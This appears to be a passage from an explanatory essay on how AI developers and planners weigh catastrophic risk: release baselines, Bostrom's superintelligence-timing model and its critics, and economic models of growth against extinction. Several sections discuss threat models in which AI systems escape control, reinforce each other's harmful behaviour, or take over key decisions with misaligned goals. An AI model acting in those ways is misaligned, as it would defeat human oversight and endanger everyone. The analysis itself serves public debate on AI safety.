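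A company can use the argument honestly only if it knows that the competitor's system is as dangerous as its own. It is hard for a company to establish how dangerous even its own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company assessing a rival's model may have only press releases and test results that are not comparable or that exaggerate the model's performance.

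The company also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some of their protections confidential, and an outsider who observes a model's behaviour may miss others. Safeguards that differ from the company's own can also protect equally well. A company that wants to release its model has a motive to see its rival's as more dangerous, so it is more likely to overrate the rival's abilities and underrate its safeguards than the reverse. Companies can reduce the problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The problem is smallest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

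### Whether restraint would leave the danger in place

Releasing a model can still add risk when a rival's model is equally capable and less protected. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would all have to hold for the release to add no risk of deliberate misuse: bad actors must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

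Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Sixty find the rival's unprotected model and manage to run it, while the other 40 know only the company's more famous product. If the company drops its safeguards, the number who get help rises from 60 to 100, even though no new capability has been created.

Accidents depend even more on the number of users. A model that gives dangerous medical advice harms the people who consult it, so a second such model with its own customers harms more people. A second model can also add to the risk of losing control. In Williams and colleagues' example, a risky model has a 1% chance of escaping, and a second one could double that. (If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is 1.99%.) Escaped models might also exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part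 2* that the risk depends on how each developer trains, tests and protects its system, and is not a fixed probability like that of a dice throw.

The argument also depends on the rival's system remaining dangerous. That is a reasonable assumption for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies. But a provider can later add safeguards to a hosted model or withdraw it, and a company that had lowered its own safeguards in the meantime would then be the source of the danger.

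### Whether restraint then only costs

The release table shows what follows if the first two steps are partly true. Suppose that a rival's system would cause a share s of the damage whatever the developer does. Delay then saves 950(1 − s) if the system is dangerous, and still loses 20 if it is safe, so it is better than release when the probability of danger exceeds

20 / (20 + 950(1 − s)).

The threshold is 2.1% when s = 0, as before, and rises to 17.4% when s = 90%. When s = 100%, delay is never better. A developer that is right about its rival therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence of danger before delaying.

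But the same reasoning applies to the benefits, because customers lose less from a delay if they can already use a rival's similar system. Suppose that the rival's system also supplies 90% of the benefit that a delay would forgo. The loss from delay falls from 20 to 2, and the threshold returns to 2/(2 + 95), or 2.1%. To be consistent, a company that discounts the danger that would exist without its system must also discount the benefits that would exist without it. The company may lose sales to the rival, but its customers do not bear that loss. The rival's system need not supply equal shares of the danger and the benefit. For example, a few attackers may search out the most dangerous tool while most ordinary users do not look for the most useful one.

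Restraint can also benefit the company even when it changes nothing else. Williams and colleagues point to its effects on public trust and legal liability. They imagine a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill even if he had never worked there, but some courts would still hold every mine liable for failing to protect him. A company that recognised a risk and later weakened its safeguards because a competitor had done so would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

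### Ten small steps

A rule that looks harmless for one release can permit a large increase in risk over many. Suppose each new model may add up to 10% to the existing risk, and the baseline then rises to include that increase. After ten releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level. A 1% annual chance of catastrophe would rise to about 2.6%.

Smaller steps do not help. Twenty releases that each add 5% to the risk multiply it by about 2.7, though each looks half as dangerous as a release that adds 10%. The rule also does not limit how quickly the steps can happen. Five companies each releasing two models a year would complete the ten steps in a year.

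*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. In the example, the first release adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.24. Limiting every release to 0.1 points would slow this growth, but the total would still double, reaching 2% instead of 2.6%. The paper also notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own earlier systems. If it does, a single company can make all ten releases itself.

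Williams and colleagues call this gradual growth a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a sudden version, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others lower theirs to stay competitive. In either case the least careful developer sets the standard. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, so a careless operator has no influence on the standard. Williams and colleagues add that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

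### A few developers with large shares

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so each one's contribution to the total risk can be significant. The idea that a single contribution is negligible comes from cases like air pollution, where one driver's exhaust makes almost no difference to a city's air. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one company stops. That company's marginal risk is 1.8 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the total, and few people would consider that a small chance of catastrophe.

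The marginal figure becomes misleading when the danger is greater. If each of the five companies has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 96.9%, and it falls only to 93.8% when one company stops. Each can then excuse its decision to continue by truthfully reporting that its withdrawal would reduce the risk by only about 3 points. The five marginal risks add up to less than 16 points, although the companies together create all 97 points.

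These figures assume that the developers' risks are independent. If all five use the same methods and would fail in the same way, the fifth adds less risk than the figures suggest. But that is no reassurance about the total risk, which only a joint decision could reduce to zero. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

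### The case against a fixed baseline

A pre-AI baseline avoids these problems but can forbid a release that adds no danger beyond what existing models already pose. Suppose a free, downloadable model already gives attackers all the help a new one would. The new model would fail the test even if it were much better at diagnosing illness, because it adds as much danger to the world of 2023 as the free model did. For open-weight releases, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model which only copies cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, though it notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with those already available.

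The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies in the table, gives further objections to a fixed standard in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Developers that keep to such a standard could be at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to sustain it without an industry-wide agreement. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a 2023 baseline gradually stops describing any situation that a decision could produce. The Forum also acknowledges the danger of a moving baseline, which it calls "risk creep", and treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

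These objections are strongest for misuse of a capability that anyone who wants it can actually get. They are weak for accidents, because each new user is exposed to the risk, and for loss of control, because each new system adds another chance of failure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to make a similar distinction. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to compare its models with open ones when deciding how well to secure them, but find it unclear whether the same applies to other safety measures.

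A developer can use both baselines, the post-AI figure to estimate what its own decision would change and the pre-AI figure to show how far the total has risen. For the tenth release in the example above, these would be 10% and 159%. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the sources of risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's current policy partly follows this advice. In it, the company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company's marginal contribution is limited. The policy's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons includes, as an example of a baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

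Publishing both figures would show the risk accumulating, but it would not determine which company has to stop when the total is too high. Anthropic says third parties should govern all the relevant developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether the arguments are good enough.

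## The expected value of waiting for people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without advanced AI is not a safe baseline. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from this fact to consider when humanity should launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest expected life.

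Bostrom's calculations take the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. This view excludes generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing, although he argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake. He sets out to study what the view implies and does not claim that it is correct.

### Launching now or never

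Suppose first that the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that new medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

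(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when x is below about 97%. The threshold formula for the release table gives the same answer. Never launching loses C = 1,360 years if the system is safe and saves B = 40 years if it is dangerous, and 1,360/1,400 is 97.1%.

The figure is so high because each person could lose only 40 years but could gain 34 times as many. If a successful launch added just 20 years, for example because ageing proved incurable, the break-even risk would be 33%. It would be 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

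Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. He wrote in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where he also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that average life expectancy goes up. It leaves out how the extra years are distributed, whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as the fiftieth, and the option of launching later. He says even his fuller models do not support a particular policy by themselves, because nobody fully controls the launch date and attempts to change it have other effects.

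### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom compares these effects using hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Let m0 be the hazard of death before the launch and m1 the hazard after a successful one. When a hazard is constant, the expected time until death is one divided by the hazard, so 40 years corresponds to m0 = 1/40 and 1,400 years to m1 = 1/1,400. The risk p that a launch kills everyone starts at p0, and safety research reduces it at a constant proportional rate k, so p = p0e^(−kt) after t years.

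The expected remaining life of someone alive today, if the launch happens at time t, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p)/m1.

The first term is the expected number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times life expectancy afterwards.

Now suppose the developer postpones the launch by a short time dt. For a person who is still alive, this has three effects:

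- The person expects to live through the extra time, a gain of dt.
- The risk of catastrophe falls by kp dt. Since a successful launch is worth 1/m1 years, this is a gain of kp dt/m1.
- The person may die before the launch, with probability m0 dt, and so miss a launch worth (1 − p)/m1 years on average. This is a loss of m0(1 − p) dt/m1.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss. They are equal when m1 + kp = m0(1 − p), so the developer should launch when the risk has fallen to

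p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k),

or at once if it is already lower. The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the date instead of the risk, t* = (1/k) ln[p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)], which is the time at which p0e^(−kt) reaches p*. If safety research makes no progress, k is zero and p* is 97.1%, the break-even risk in the choice between now and never.

With an initial risk of 50%, the rule gives:

| Rate of safety progress, k | Launch when risk falls to | Wait |
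|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.4% | None |
| 0.1 | 19.4% | 9.5 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years |

(Bostrom states progress as a percentage fall per year. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to k = 0.105, for which he gives a wait of 9.4 years.)

Of the three rates, the middle one, k = 0.1, gives the longest wait. At k = 0.01, a year of waiting initially adds about 7 years of expected life through greater safety, plus the year itself, but loses 17.5 years through deaths before the launch, so waiting is a mistake from the start. At k = 0.1, the safety gain is initially 70 years, so waiting is worthwhile, but researchers need most of a decade to bring the risk down to 19.4%. At k = 1, it is worth waiting until the risk is much lower, but this takes only three years. For an initial risk of 50%, the longest wait at any rate is about 9.6 years, at k = 0.08.

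An earlier model, from Binder (2021), compares the one-off risk of launching with the background risk that builds up while humanity waits. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If safety means the chance of success, 1 − p, that condition is kp/(1 − p) = m0, or p = m0/(m0 + k). This is Bostrom's rule without m1, and at k = 0.1 it gives a threshold of 20%, compared with 19.4% under Bostrom's full rule.

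The choice of background hazard matters much more. Bostrom uses the risk that an individual dies, 2.5% a year. Someone concerned with the survival of humanity would use the risk of human extinction. If that risk were 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and k = 0.1, the developer should wait until the risk of launching had fallen to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that would take 39 years.

The 2.5% annual death rate is also too high for the next few years, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. Some 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), about 0.75% of the world's population. An average of 40 remaining years is compatible with this lower rate because most people now alive will die decades from now. Assuming a constant rate moves many of those deaths into the near future, which makes waiting look worse than it is. The stopping rule depends on the death rate at the time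 of the decision. With m0 at 0.75% and k = 0.1, the threshold is about 6%, and the risk takes 21 years to fall from 50% to that level. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so their best launch date is between 9.5 and 21 years away.

### Discounting, quality and diminishing utility

Bostrom then changes how the years are valued. The table below shows the best wait in several versions of his model, all with safety progress of 10% a year.

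| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% annual discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, later life ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good, diminishing utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

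A 3% discount rate means each year of life counts for about 3% less than the one before it, just because it comes later. This reduces the value of an ordinary remaining life from 40 years to 18, and that of a 1,400-year life to 33. A launch then has much less to gain, and the break-even risk in the choice between launching now and never launching drops from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, discounting at a rate ρ changes the threshold to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + k), so the developer should wait for a lower risk.

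Discounting shortens the wait instead if life after the launch is much better, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement. When later life is twice as good and the initial risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. But even if later life were infinitely good, the developer should wait whenever the risk exceeded (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + k), or 34% with the table's figures, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching that life.

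Diminishing utility means extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom represents this attitude with the utility function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where x is the discounted amount of good life and γ measures the aversion to risk. He uses γ = 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life. A person with this utility function would accept the gamble only if the chance of winning were at least 60%. Adding this utility function alone lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%. Nobody knows whether such estimates apply to lives lasting centuries. Someone who cared little about living beyond 100 would have far less reason to gamble.

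### People who cannot wait

The best launch date differs between people, because the old and the ill are more likely to die while they wait. Suppose two people face an initial risk of 50%, with k = 0.1, and both would live for 1,400 years after a successful launch. By the stopping rule, the one with 60 expected years left would do best to wait 13 years. The one with 10 expected years left would do best with a launch within a month, and would have only a 27% chance of surviving the 13 years. People whose present lives are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

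Many views of social policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this priority makes the best launch date earlier, because the sick and the old are among the worse off. He rejects the idea that the young have a stronger claim because they have had fewer years. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have the better claim.

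The launch date would be considerably later if 70 years made a full life and later years added little, because an early launch could deprive the young of a full life that the old have already had. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worthless only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

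The argument from priority also depends on the worse off receiving the new treatments. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that life expectancy would barely change if only 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400, whereas in the model everybody does. Poor people would bear the full risk of the launch, but if the treatments reached them decades late, many would die before benefiting.

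### A short pause once the capability exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a superintelligent system is technically ready to launch, because researchers can then examine the system itself, run it in confinement and use its abilities in their work, instead of studying only its predecessors. He therefore divides the time before launch into a first phase, which lasts until the capability exists, and a deliberate pause. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years and to 2% after that.

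At these rates the risk falls by 48% in the first 16 months. If the capability already existed and the slower of the two later rates applied, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 16 months for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. A developer that began with a 50% risk of killing everyone would therefore launch after 16 months with a 26% risk.

These lengths are not precise. Pauses of 3.6 months, 16 months and 6.3 years end exactly when one of the assumed periods of progress ends, so they mostly reproduce Bostrom's guesses about how long rapid progress would last. The case for a pause at that stage depends on a weaker claim, that a month spent studying the finished system improves safety more than a month spent preparing for it. The claim is plausible, although a system dangerous enough to need the pause may also be dangerous to run in a laboratory.

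The same claim leads Bostrom to favour speed before the pause, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the capability is five years away, the initial risk is 20%, and safety research lowers it by 5% a year until then. A developer that could skip the five years should skip them and then pause for 16 months. With an initial risk of 80%, it should use the five years and then pause for another 2.2 years.

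He finds such a pause most attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead over competitors on extra precautions, because the pause then ends by itself when a rival catches up. He put the lead of whichever company was ahead in early 2026 at a few months. Bostrom worries that a pause under a single dominant authority might never end. A commenter feared that the model itself had this defect, since a planner who repeated the calculation every year might always find that it was best to wait a few more years. But the threshold p* stays the same while the risk falls, so a planner who follows the rule eventually launches. The danger comes from people who do not follow it, for example because those in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer another delay. (Bostrom also models a policy that responds to safety tests and lists ways in which a pause could backfire.)

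### How long people would live

In the paper, Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill 20-year-olds. He told a commenter that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily. Once the number is large, its exact value has little effect on the best time to launch. With an initial risk of 50% and k = 0.1, the best wait is 20 years if people would live for another 60 years, 11.4 years if they would live for another 200, and 9.2 years if they would live for ever. The original calculation gave 9.5 years.

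Failure could also be better or worse than the model assumes. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would raise how much risk of losing control is tolerable. Another commenter fears that people could be trapped in servitude, perhaps under a few people whom the system obeys. The simple model cannot represent a life worse than death, because it assigns zero remaining years to a failed launch. Someone who thought such lives likely should accept much less risk.

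Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, which would lower m0 in the stopping rule. If the hazard of death fell at once to 1/200, the best wait from an initial risk of 50% at k = 0.1 would rise from 9.5 years to 25. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch after 50 years. Their risk of dying in the meantime would be lower than the risk over 10 years at present mortality. In his model of the deliberate pause, he also considers a case where mortality falls to 1/1,400 as soon as the capability exists. With an initial risk of 50%, this lengthens the pause from 16 months to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%.

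Critics on the forum complained that Bostrom treats this possibility as a variation on the main model and never estimates how likely it is. Some preferred cryonics, the preservation of bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but noted that very few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which he counts as another reason to pause late.

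### If safety progress is uncertain

The simplest version of the stopping rule needs a known and constant rate of progress, k, which nobody has measured. Under the rule, a developer that faces a 50% risk would launch immediately if k is 0.01 and wait 9.5 years if k is 0.1. Launching too early loses more expected years here than waiting too long. Launching at once yields 700 expected years at either rate, while waiting 9.5 years yields 899 if k is 0.1 and 611 if k is 0.01. A developer that thought the two rates equally likely would expect 755 years from waiting, so it should wait.

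Progress could also stop. If research could remove the obvious faults but never bring the risk below 30%, the developer would wait forever for the risk to fall to the 19.4% that the rule requires at k = 0.1. It should instead launch soon after progress stopped, because more people would die during further waiting and the launch would be no safer. This follows only if one accepts the rest of the model, including the assumption that future generations carry no weight.

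### Leaving out future people

A small concern for later generations makes the recommended wait much longer. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the timing model for people who would give up 10% of their maximum life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come after them. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy for people alive today would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. The commenter chose the 10% sacrifice for illustration and did not derive it from a moral theory, but the result shows that the case for an early launch in this example depends on giving future people almost no weight.

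Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view after weighing everything. He thinks it might have some votes in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of competing moral theories, and that it is worth knowing how it would vote. He also argued that voters and governments spend far more on the living than on people who might exist in the distant future. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, which the model counts as no loss once everyone now alive has died. Bostrom's point about government spending does not answer this objection, because a government that spends little on the distant future may still regard extinction as a disaster.

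### Killing 97% of people for certain

The most direct criticism of the 97% figure starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A commenter imagines a superintelligence that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Most people would find this bargain monstrous, but in the now-or-never model it is equivalent to a 97% risk of killing everyone, because average life expectancy is the same. The commenter adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the 97% risk of killing everyone is worse, because in the bargain some people survive to have descendants.

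Bostrom answered that he had never called the gamble acceptable, and that his later models include some of what the simple one leaves out. He also saw moral differences between the bargain and the gamble. Killing randomly chosen people may differ from allowing technology to progress, and the bargain leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives, while everyone in the gamble shares the same fate.

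The commenter replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the stopping rule calls for a launch when the risk is still 32%. Bostrom's appeal to inequality gives an egalitarian some reason to prefer the gamble to the bargain. His distinction between killing people and allowing progress is less convincing, since someone has to launch the system, and a company that did so knowing of a 32% risk would be doing more than allowing progress.

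### Consent and people's actual preferences

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects to the person-affecting limit itself. He calls it a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now and leaving the one that includes future generations for later. When a forum critic raised a similar worry, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper as vague support for acceleration.

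Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. It counts years of good life, but many people also want their children to thrive and humanity to continue. He guesses that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject the question instead of answering 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the model could reply that people misjudge their own interests, but Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a large risk of death on them for that reason.

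Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for others now alive. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may want an earlier one for her sake, so he expects the two effects roughly to cancel out. He leaves the wish for humanity to survive to the separate analysis of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. That division may be convenient for research, but people asked to accept the risk have both kinds of preference at once.

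Häggström's main demand is informed consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He thinks Bostrom's silence about consent suggests a shockingly elitist attitude. The comparison with surgery invites this objection, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a failed launch. When a forum commenter made a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the risks, and that the consequences of a choice can be studied separately from who should make it.

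That answers the objection that the calculation has a planner decide in the patient's place, but it leaves open who may authorise a launch. A majority vote would not protect every individual as consent protects a patient, since the outvoted minority would face the same risk as everyone else. A vote to wait would also bind people who did not agree to it, including terminally ill people whose only hope of a cure might be an early launch. Häggström's rule treats not launching as the default that needs no permission, which will appeal to anyone who gives harms more weight than missed benefits.

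## Economic growth, future generations and very small probabilities

Two people can agree on every probability in the release table and still choose differently because they disagree about the payoffs. When extinction is a possible outcome, the payoffs depend heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, whether future generations count, and how to treat very unlikely but enormous gains and losses.

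### How long to run a risky technology

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. The figures below come from his earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines a planner who can run an AI technology for T years. Each year, the technology raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a chance δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT).

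Let u(c) be the utility of consuming c a year, with death at zero, and let u′(c) be the utility of one extra unit of consumption. A year of life is then worth

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so the planner should stop when v(c) = g/δ. In the United States, a year of life is typically valued at about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk (both invented figures), the planner should run it until v reaches 10.

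How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Utility is then 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become.

| Curvature, γ | Consumption grows by a factor of | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
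|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never start, even when γ is 1.

Jones's planner averages over rich and poor people, but the poor have more reason to accept the risk. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5, and someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13. At an annual risk of 1%, the first would want to start the technology and the second would not.

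### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept.

| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
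|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7. If living standards would otherwise stay the same, that gain would justify a risk of up to one in seven. Ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain, once later years are discounted, so the limit falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. Slides by Jones (2025) give a limit of "2% or less" for faster growth with γ at 2 or 3, so the 4.9% may be somewhat high.

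This ceiling does not limit the benefit of a lower death rate. The planner discounts the future at 2% a year, of which 1 percentage point is the chance of dying. Halving that chance lowers the discount rate to 1.5% and makes the future a third more valuable, which alone justifies a 25% risk. Longer lives therefore matter far more than wealth in the economic case for developing AI quickly, as they do in Bostrom's calculation for people now alive.

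Giving future people more weight does not always make Jones's planner more cautious. If AI brings only wealth and γ is above 1, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, a planner who hardly discounts the future should accept a risk of more than 90%. That figure assumes a fixed birth rate, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In Jones's simpler example, where the number of births is constant and lifespans double, the highest acceptable risk is 50%. Both results assume that the value of an outcome rises in proportion to population.

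Jones notes that his model leaves out waiting until the technology is safer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of a pause. Its author reported in August 2025 that the original code had missed some of the best solutions, and that with the corrected code, a pause is the best option in some cases.

### What a lower risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and considers how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which exceeds annual GDP per head of about $85,000. By this measure, a delay that removed one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth up to 14 months of American GDP, even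 if the value of future generations were ignored. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

He then models how much risk the money would remove. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years. Safety spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, although it is zero in a third of them.

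Spending 15.8% of GDP is hard to reconcile with a $10 million value of life. Over ten years it comes to about $134,000 per person, while removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth about $33,000. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, because the model's period lasts ten years but the value of life is stated in single years of consumption. If both are measured in years, Jones's equation supports no spending when the initial risk is 1%, and 15.8% of GDP when it is 10%. Heavy spending may still be justified, since he cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the case for it requires a higher risk than he assumes, or a cheaper way to reduce it.

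### Two models with the same curvature

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the danger into four steps. AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p1 and takes over the main decisions with probability p2. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p3. If they do not, they may go wrong later in a way nobody can correct, with probability p4. The probability of catastrophe is

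p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4,

which is 19% if each step has a probability of one half.

Their planner chooses between a world without a takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and one in which AI runs the economy and growth is much faster. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept the following dangers:

| Curvature | Highest risk of immediate extinction | Earliest date of certain extinction |
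|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | After 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | After 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | After 379 years |

In the last column, the planner agrees to certain extinction because, at a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after year 196 has only about 0.28% of the total weight. (Growiec and Prettner's text gives this figure as 0.0028%, apparently by adding a percent sign to the proportion 0.0028 without converting it.)

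At a curvature of 2, Jones's planner accepts a risk of several per cent, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts about one in 100,000. Most of the difference comes from how good they assume life already is. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results are consistent with present consumption about 47,000 times that level. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Utility is then so close to its upper bound that growth can add almost nothing. With Jones's value of life, the same formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 7.8%. Curvature above 1 therefore favours caution in both models, but the very low risk tolerances depend on an assumption that few people's choices about risk and money would support.

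Curvature also determines whether a more patient planner accepts more or less risk. When the discount rate in Growiec and Prettner's model falls from 3% to 0.2%, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 45% to 88% at a curvature of 1, because the growing wealth of later centuries counts for more. At a curvature of 1.5, the acceptable risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08%.

### Growth as a way out of danger

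In these models, faster growth either creates the risk or leaves it unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth can lower the total risk of extinction. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology in which the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 2.5%. Stopping partway through the stage would be the worst choice, because a constant annual risk makes extinction certain in the long run.

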